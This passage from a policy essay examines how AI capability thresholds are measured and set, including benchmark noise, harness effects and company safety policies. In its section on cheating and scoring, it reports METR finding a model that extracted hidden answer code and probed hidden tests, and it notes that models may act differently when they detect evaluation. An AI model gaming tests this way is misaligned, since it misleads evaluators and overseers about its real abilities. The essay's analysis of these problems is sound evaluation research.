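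Using more tasks reduces both errors at once, but it costs more. If testers had to time three people on each of 400 eight-hour tasks, they would need 9,600 hours of skilled work, or nearly $1 million at $100 an hour. Adding tasks also reduces errors only slowly for models very close to the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 49% would still complete at least 200 of 400 tasks about 36% of the time, and it would take nearly 10,000 tasks to reduce that chance of reaching 50% to 2.5%.

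A buffer zone avoids most wrong decisions by putting off the difficult ones. That works if somebody decides in advance what happens to a model in the zone. The zone favours the developer if the model may be released while testers prepare a second round, and caution if the developer must wait.

Confidence rules shift the burden of proof. A regulator that must be confident that a model is above the threshold before acting will spare harmless models but miss most of those slightly above it. This suits a threshold with severe consequences, such as a ban. If the regulator must instead be confident that a model is below the threshold before clearing it, it will flag most models that are slightly below. That error is easier to accept if the only consequence is another review.

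The burden of proof also affects how many tasks a developer includes in a test. If a regulator may act only when it is confident that a model is above the line, a developer that runs its own tests gains by using few tasks. With ten tasks, the model would have to solve nine before the regulator could act, and a model that solves 55% of such tasks on average would do that only about 2% of the time. If the developer has to prove that its model is below the line, it has a reason to pay for a larger test.

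These calculations assume the tasks are independent, which is optimistic. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of similar ones. If the 40 tasks in the example came from ten families of four, and a model always solved either all or none of a family, the test would effectively have only ten independent tasks. The 45% model would then reach the pass mark about half the time. Having the model repeat each task would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

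### The lack of a unit

Unlike a kilogram, an hour of time horizon may not represent the same amount everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If a regulator spaced its thresholds evenly on this scale, the steps between them would differ in difficulty.

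The name also misleads people, because a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. One of the measure's main authors warned in a January note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed another unit, perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower number is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight on average (a geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8. Testers can calculate it exactly, without sampling tasks or judging answers.

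But the number depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Take two models that assign the same probability, 2^−3300, to a whole document. If one splits the document into 1,100 tokens and the other into 1,320, their perplexities are

2^(3300 ÷ 1100) = 8

2^(3300 ÷ 1320) ≈ 5.7

The second looks better without predicting the document any better. Testers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pre-training, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 can do far more. Perplexity is as precise as a count, but a threshold based on it would have missed most of that progress.

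A single score also depends on the mix of tasks in the test, which the score doesn't show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed different kinds of research work on their own. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The average would be 46% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 54.5% if half the tasks were monitoring and the rest were split evenly. Whether the agents crossed a 50% threshold would therefore depend on which mix of tasks the test's designers considered typical of research.

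### Cheating and the scoring rule

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate solutions designed to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work.

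| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has some merit. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can solve the task, but it might be able to, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate it. In a test of hacking ability, finding a flaw in the test software is close to the skill that the testers want to measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

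METR reports that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Models may behave differently when they detect a test. Inspectors counting warheads face neither problem, though officials may try to hide some of the warheads.

### The test set-up

A model needs software called a harness to take a test. The harness passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Its influence is especially clear in results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score reflects how much of the games a model solves and how few moves it needs compared with people.

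ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, one for each test harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a harness that kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning testers allowed. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness.

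ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores from both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Readers can easily confuse the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

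OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that such changes can raise the score of a finished model. The company's engineers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without further training, and the model produced a sixth as much output. A 25% threshold would have exempted the model under the official harness but covered it under the engineers' settings. An H100's TPP, by contrast, stays at 15,830 whatever software its owner runs.

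OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind with Astra. Other tests are less sensitive. When METR moved its original tasks to different testing software, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270 minutes. Those changes are small compared with the confidence intervals.

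For a threshold on dangerous capabilities, the stronger harness is usually the better choice, since people who want to misuse a model will look for the tools that work best. A standard harness suits comparisons between companies, but it could leave a capable model below the threshold because the model's memory works differently. If regulators use the strongest known harness, though, someone may invent a better one after the model's release. The regulator would then have to retest old models, and a developer could acquire new duties without having changed anything.

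### Errors in the tests

Some tests also mark correct answers as wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that could reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems are 16% of the full set, so a programmer who solved all 500 correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores.

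Even a mathematics test can contain many errors, although a proof is either right or wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them. When METR updated its own test in January, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on.

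Errors of this kind distort the scores of strong models most. If the grading rejects correct answers on 16% of problems, a weak model that solves a tenth of the problems loses a point or two, while a very strong one can lose 16 points. Two models of very different strength may then have similar scores. The errors are also hard to notice early on, when models fail most problems anyway. OpenAI's auditors started from the problems that models kept failing, and such failures look suspicious only when the model is good.

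### Tests that stop separating models

Scores on hard AI tests have recently risen sharply within months. When Epoch released FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 98% on the corrected version. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, scores rose in 2026 from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra.

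A test cannot distinguish well between models that score near its maximum. The corrected top tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so Astra's score of 98% means it missed one, and a much stronger model could solve at most one more. If a regulator had set a threshold of 90% in 2025, a model would have crossed it about a year later, and the test would not have shown how far later models exceeded it. Compute has no maximum, and the same unit measures both 10^21 and 10^27 FLOP.

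In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that its task set, which it had enlarged in January, was also nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of what the model could not do. The upper end of METR's interval for the model was therefore as high as 66 hours.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real research, but experts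 have to score them because automatic scoring no longer works, and rival companies or governments could easily disagree with the experts' judgments.

### From a score to harm

Governments care about a warhead because they know roughly what it would destroy, but an AI model's test score is much more loosely connected to damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that many rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to actual attacks.

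Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to make the connection explicit:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The chance that an attack with several steps succeeds can be estimated by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attack has five steps and human attackers succeed at each one 60% of the time, so they complete the whole attack in 0.6^5, or 7.8%, of attempts. A model that raised the success rate at one step to 90% would do very well on a test of that step, but it would raise the success rate of the whole attack only to 11.7%. Raising all five steps to 90% would bring it to 59%.

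With 1,000 attempts a year and €1 million of harm per success, the model that helps with one step would add about €39 million of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor for the conditions of release. If vetting customers cut attackers' use to a fifth of that level, the added harm would fall to about €8 million. Publishing the weights could raise it above €39 million, because users could remove the safeguards. The test score would be the same in all three cases. The researchers say they chose the values in their own risk model largely by judgement, so the method makes assumptions visible but does not make the resulting threshold precise.

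In biology, they found the evidence too thin to propose a number. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Half could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

Models had done very well on written biology tests, but only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though chance could still explain the gap. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval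 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence against treating a written test as a measure of what a beginner can do in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that AI gives little help, because so few people finished the whole series that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. A trial like this takes months to organise, run and analyse, while a developer can run a written test in a day. Regulators therefore have to choose between outdated trial results and current written-test results that are a less direct measure of the harm.

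Software has a similar gap between tests and real work, though the data are better. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of a few hours. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The models and tasks were different, so the difference between these figures is not an exact measure of the gap. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap to real work is growing. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, saying that METR's test reveals almost nothing about the future of work, partly because the human completion times came from so few people. That seems too strong, since OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled between March and October.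 The tests seem to get the direction of change right, but a rule that depends on a particular value needs more accuracy than that.

### Conventions and shared procedures

Physical counts also rest on conventions. For example, New START counted each bomber as one warhead, and the naval powers left fuel out of a ship's weight. The resulting figures were poor measures of military strength, but they mostly worked as limits because each side could apply the same convention to the same object and get the same answer.

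A shared test procedure could do the same for capability. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all companies and a common way of measuring it, which outsiders could audit. Companies could still set stricter limits. To be useful, the procedure would have to specify the tasks, the harness, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the rule for uncertain results. METR would then have one figure for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of three. That figure might still misstate the model's real ability, but everyone who followed the procedure would get the same result, and a developer could run it before release.

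In arms control, both governments knew what the bomber rule left out, but nobody knows how much ability a capability test misses until someone finds a better harness. A counting rule can also last for decades, while a test becomes less useful as models improve or its tasks leak into training data. Testers then have to replace the tasks, which changes what they measure. They can partly correct for this by running older models on the new tasks to see how the two scales compare. METR did this in January for 14 of its 33 models, but developers had already withdrawn some of the others.

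Rivals would also have to trust the tasks. A developer that sees them in advance can train its model on them, and if only one government holds them, the other may suspect it of choosing tasks that suit its own companies. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile to inspect only after the hosts had made their declaration. Testers could similarly wait until the developer had handed over its model, then draw tasks at random from a large pool to which both sides had contributed. A developer could practise on published examples and estimate its score, but if its model was close to the threshold, it would not know the result until after the draw.

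## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds for their own models. Each would state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, according to a UK Government press release. A company that could not keep the risk below that threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. In Seoul, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds, but Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that nobody had yet published a generally accepted set.

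A company can prepare for a threshold it wrote itself, so predictability matters here mainly to outsiders, such as customers, regulators and rival companies deciding how careful to be. The policies are also evidence about how long a threshold's number or wording lasts, and about stability between rivals.

### Numbers and descriptions

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of these policies. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment of a model, and eight set conditions for halting development. The table summarises the thresholds of three leading companies.

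| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training. A higher level covers models that can replace scarce expertise | "High": meaningful help to novices with known threats. "Critical": help to experts with new ones, or doing all the work without people | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
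| Cyberattacks | None | "High": automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. "Critical": doing the same against many hardened systems | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | AI that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

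Only the last row has numbers, where a company can compare the pace of progress with an earlier trend. The other thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "severe". Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore be rated "High" under OpenAI's policy without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

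A numerical threshold is not necessarily measurable. Jackson and colleagues cite the AI company Magic, whose critical level includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover new "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker. To apply this threshold, testers would have to know what such a discovery costs the attacker with and without the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve policies on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written better policies without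 new research. The grades cover only the written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires. California's SB 53 allows fines for developers that break their own policies, which gives them a reason to promise less than they do in practice.

### Anthropic's early numbers

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause if it could not implement the next level's safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

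Anthropic's early policy required it to test its models again after each fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every three months. The tests also had to give a warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the tests had to give a warning from 10^26 onward. A model just below 10^26 would pass, but the next test, at just under 4 × 10^26, would give a warning before the model reached the dangerous level.

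Anthropic could not measure this margin reliably. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the margin (Anthropic, 2026). The company had also finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks and left out some basic elicitation techniques. It considered the resulting risk minimal.

The second version of the policy, published the same month, dropped the sixfold margin and extended the three-month interval to six months. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of changes that the three-month interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that the best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve them in advance.

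These reasons are plausible, given how quickly AI tests go out of date. But the change also made it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to its policy, because experts can disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold much more easily than about whether a test is three days late.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. As a precaution, it activated the third safety level, ASL-3, which it had promised for models over that threshold. ASL-3 added filters to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

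In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger was many users getting around the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. That may be right, but a company has the strongest incentive to relax a requirement just before having to meet it, as the commitment problem predicts.

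Anthropic's next difficult case was automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out a crossing. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The threshold thus led to extra work before Anthropic considered it crossed.

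### The end of the pledge to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise to pause and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on all developers. If one careful developer paused while others continued, it said, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

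Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model above its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has made that case or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' safeguards.

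The policy does not say how many months make a lead "significant". If Anthropic and a careless rival both reached the threshold in the same month, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and one competitor would lack strong safeguards. Competition would also put the most pressure on safety in this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but has not promised to.

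Conditional promises can still help keep a rivalry stable if each side can see what the other is doing. New START's limits were conditional in practice, since either country could withdraw, but inspectors could count warheads. AI companies have no comparable way to inspect each other's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risk relative to competitors.

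The original pledge was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in it that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. Observers who relied on the pledge may therefore have misjudged it, though a promise to pause restrains a developer more if revising it is embarrassing.

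Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with regular risk reports and a list of safety goals with dates. It describes the goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished building an improved internal system for finding ways around its filters in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Outsiders can check whether a deadline was met more easily than whether a risk is acceptable, but meeting deadlines does not show that the safeguards are good enough for the next model.

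### Rewriting a threshold that models had already crossed

Version 3.0 kept a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced expert teams cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 did not cross it. The company acknowledged that, on a literal reading, Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave such teams significant help, as Anterola and colleagues report. But it argued that this reading did not match the risk the threshold was meant to address.

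A month later Anthropic rewrote the threshold. It now covers models that can replace the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The model must enable a well-funded team to complete the whole process without the leading specialist it would otherwise need, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

The new wording is more specific and gives testers a clearer question to answer, but it also sets a threshold that is harder for a model to cross. Anthropic may have been correcting a badly written sentence, since "significant help" could include finding a useful scientific paper. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change corrects the policy or weakens it when the company making the change benefits from it. If Anthropic had already published examples of a model just above the threshold and one just below it, readers could have checked whether the new wording still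 separated the two.

### The doubled-pace test

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to a number. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and use it three times as efficiently, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year.

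Doubling the researchers' productivity would not meet the test, because research also depends on other things, such as the number of chips available for experiments. Version 3.0 left unclear whether the test referred to productivity or progress, and Anthropic clarified this in April 2026.

It changed the test again in July, requiring progress to also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. Suppose the best models' scores on some index have long risen by 15 points a year, and a chip shortage would now slow this to 7 points if AI research tools weren't keeping it at 15. This part of the test would be met under the April wording, because progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Under the July wording, scores would have to rise by 30 points a year.

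Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady trend might continue without accelerating. This is reasonable, but the new test could miss a company that depended on AI for more than half of its progress, even though its staff might struggle to check so much automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

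METR estimated in November that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. This was just under the doubled pace, and the estimate's interval extended well above it. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold and might not notice in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. When it filed, Anthropic had not judged any current model to be over the threshold. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

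Anthropic has also slowed its development of new models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that a six-week delay will apply until January and the company will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the decision was not a response to particular incidents. If the slowdown is voluntary, it shows that a company can act without a binding threshold, but it gives rivals little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do next time.

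### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has kept the same two levels, "High" and "Critical", since its April 2025 framework, and has often applied them before it was sure a model had reached them. In 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, also as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

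Precautionary ratings partly solve the problem of uncertain tests, because OpenAI does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards. They also make the effective threshold lower than the written one, so restrictions come earlier than customers who read only the definition would expect. Once a company has rated one model High without firm evidence, it will find it hard to rate a stronger successor lower. The label may then apply to every leading model and no longer distinguish between them.

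OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a threshold working as promised. OpenAI rated the model High for cyberattacks in April 2026, and Anterola and colleagues report that the company added safeguards, started an access programme for trusted users and published the test results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better than GPT-5.5 on a test of a complete network attack, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because version 3.0 had dropped cyberattacks as a category. Earlier versions had mentioned cyberattacks but put off setting a threshold. A company can still restrict a model without a threshold, but outsiders then cannot hold it to a stated commitment.

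OpenAI's Critical threshold is a harder test of a company's commitment than its High threshold. The company's 2025 framework required safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model both before release and during development. It also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the company's strengthened controls.

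OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and press reports. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in this area.

The threshold clearly had consequences, since OpenAI paused some work and restricted access to the model. It is harder to say whether OpenAI did everything it had promised, because the framework had not specified in advance which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level. OpenAI could therefore decide both what the standard was and when it had met it. A rival or regulator could have predicted that a Critical rating would lead to stronger controls, but not that a release would follow two days later.

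### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

The expected-harm formula from the last section shows how to work backwards from a tolerable level of risk to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A regulator decides how much additional harm it will accept, then calculates the chance of success that would cause it:

highest acceptable chance = chance without AI + tolerated extra harm ÷ (attempts × harm per success)

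Suppose criminals make 2,000 attempts a year at a certain attack, 5% succeed, and each success costs €1 million. The regulator will tolerate another €20 million of harm a year:

5% + €20 million ÷ (2,000 × €1 million) = 6%

The regulator then needs evidence of how test scores relate to real attacks. If models that solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks raise attackers' chance of success from 5% to 6%, the capability threshold is 40%.

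The result also depends on who can use the model. If a developer's customer vetting keeps out four-fifths of the attackers, the same tolerance permits a 10% chance for those who still get access, so the threshold can be higher. A single capability threshold for all models would be too strict for vetted access, too lenient for published weights, or both.

Errors in the assumptions cause errors in the threshold. If there were 20,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000, the acceptable chance would fall from 6% to 5.1%, a difference too small for a test to detect.

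### A cyber model with illustrative numbers

Anterola and colleagues used this approach to compare the companies' thresholds. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose values for ten kinds of attack so that the ten added up to $500 billion. They then estimated what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. The table shows four of the ten kinds of attack.

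| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeovers at large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| New flaws used against well-defended organisations | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |

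All ten kinds together add $67.9 billion. The researchers compare this with the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 uses in its definition of a catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and their total covers a year of mostly small ones.

To bring the total from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of its level with public access. The researchers present this percentage as a target for auditors to check. Based on their guesses about how well safeguards work, ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion of added harm, while limiting access to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion. Publishing the weights would double the total to $135.8 billion.

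The total is a poor measure of the ability that companies worry about most. Mythos Preview's success at complete network attacks affects two of the ten kinds of attack and adds $18 billion to the total. Without it, the total would still be $49.9 billion, mainly from phishing and fraud. A $1 billion threshold would therefore have applied to much weaker models too, and would not have shown when models became able to break into a company's network by themselves.

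Some of the inputs also contradict each other. The 60% success rate comes from a simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. When the researchers multiplied another study's estimates of the chance of success at each step, they got 8.4%. With that value, attacks on large companies would add $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion. The researchers report this difference but don't resolve it.

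Other assumptions lead to an underestimate. The calculation covers only additional attacks, not those criminals would have attempted anyway. If AI also raised these criminals' success rate against large companies to 60%, from the model's baseline of 50%, the harm would increase by another $20 billion. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which leads to an overestimate. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

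### A threshold at the first complete attack

Because of these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on the 32-step simulated network attack rather than the dollar figures. Safeguards would begin when a model first completes the attack. Every company would run the test with the same software and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, while earlier models never succeeded. Under this rule, both models' developers would have had to add safeguards in April 2026.

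The researchers set the threshold at the first success because it marks a visible change, which makes it a kind of focal point. They would have to defend a value such as 5% against 4% or 6%. Higher levels would cover models that find unknown flaws in real software, and then models that break into hardened targets.

To guard against lucky results, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero before safeguards are triggered. With the chosen method, however, any success meets this condition. One success in ten attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. In practice a single success would trigger the safeguards, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. The proposal requires companies to fix the number of attempts in advance, but it would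 also have to be the same for all companies.

### Missing evidence in biology

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are similar, all referring roughly to help for people without advanced expertise. Anterola and colleagues still could not turn them into a number, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they cause. Cybercriminals, by contrast, attack constantly, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with records of real incidents.

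The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI models already do very well on written tests of the early stages, and they score more than twice as high as experts on questions about practical virology. But the later stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill, so better planning alone adds little to the chance of completing the attack. These barriers could weaken as automated laboratories and biological design software improve.

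Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process, comparing plans that people wrote with and without a model. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without a model. Plans written with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the threshold of two Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. The models may also have detected that they were being tested.

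For the threshold the researchers would like to use, experts would estimate, with ranges, how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A computer would combine these estimates in many simulated scenarios. Safeguards might begin if AI at least doubled the overall chance of success in the scenario at the 90th percentile and the improvement came from the difficult practical stages. Nobody has yet collected these estimates with a method that all companies accept. Even with such estimates, the result would rest on expert judgement about attacks that have never happened.

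### A common threshold for the pace of AI research

Anterola and colleagues are more confident about automated AI research because they can measure progress without predicting a particular kind of harm. Under their proposal, a company crosses the common threshold when its models improve at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for at least three months.

They derive this from the existing policies. Suppose normal progress is 16 points a year on an index of test scores. At Anthropic's doubled pace, a company gains 32 points in a year, 16 more than normal. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, it gains 20 points in three months instead of the normal 4, which is also 16 more. The two thresholds therefore correspond to the same extra progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three.

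Anterola and colleagues then applied their threshold to Mythos Preview. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and took the scores from a chart in the company's report on the model. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145:

recent pace = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

For the earlier trend, they used Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 about a year later:

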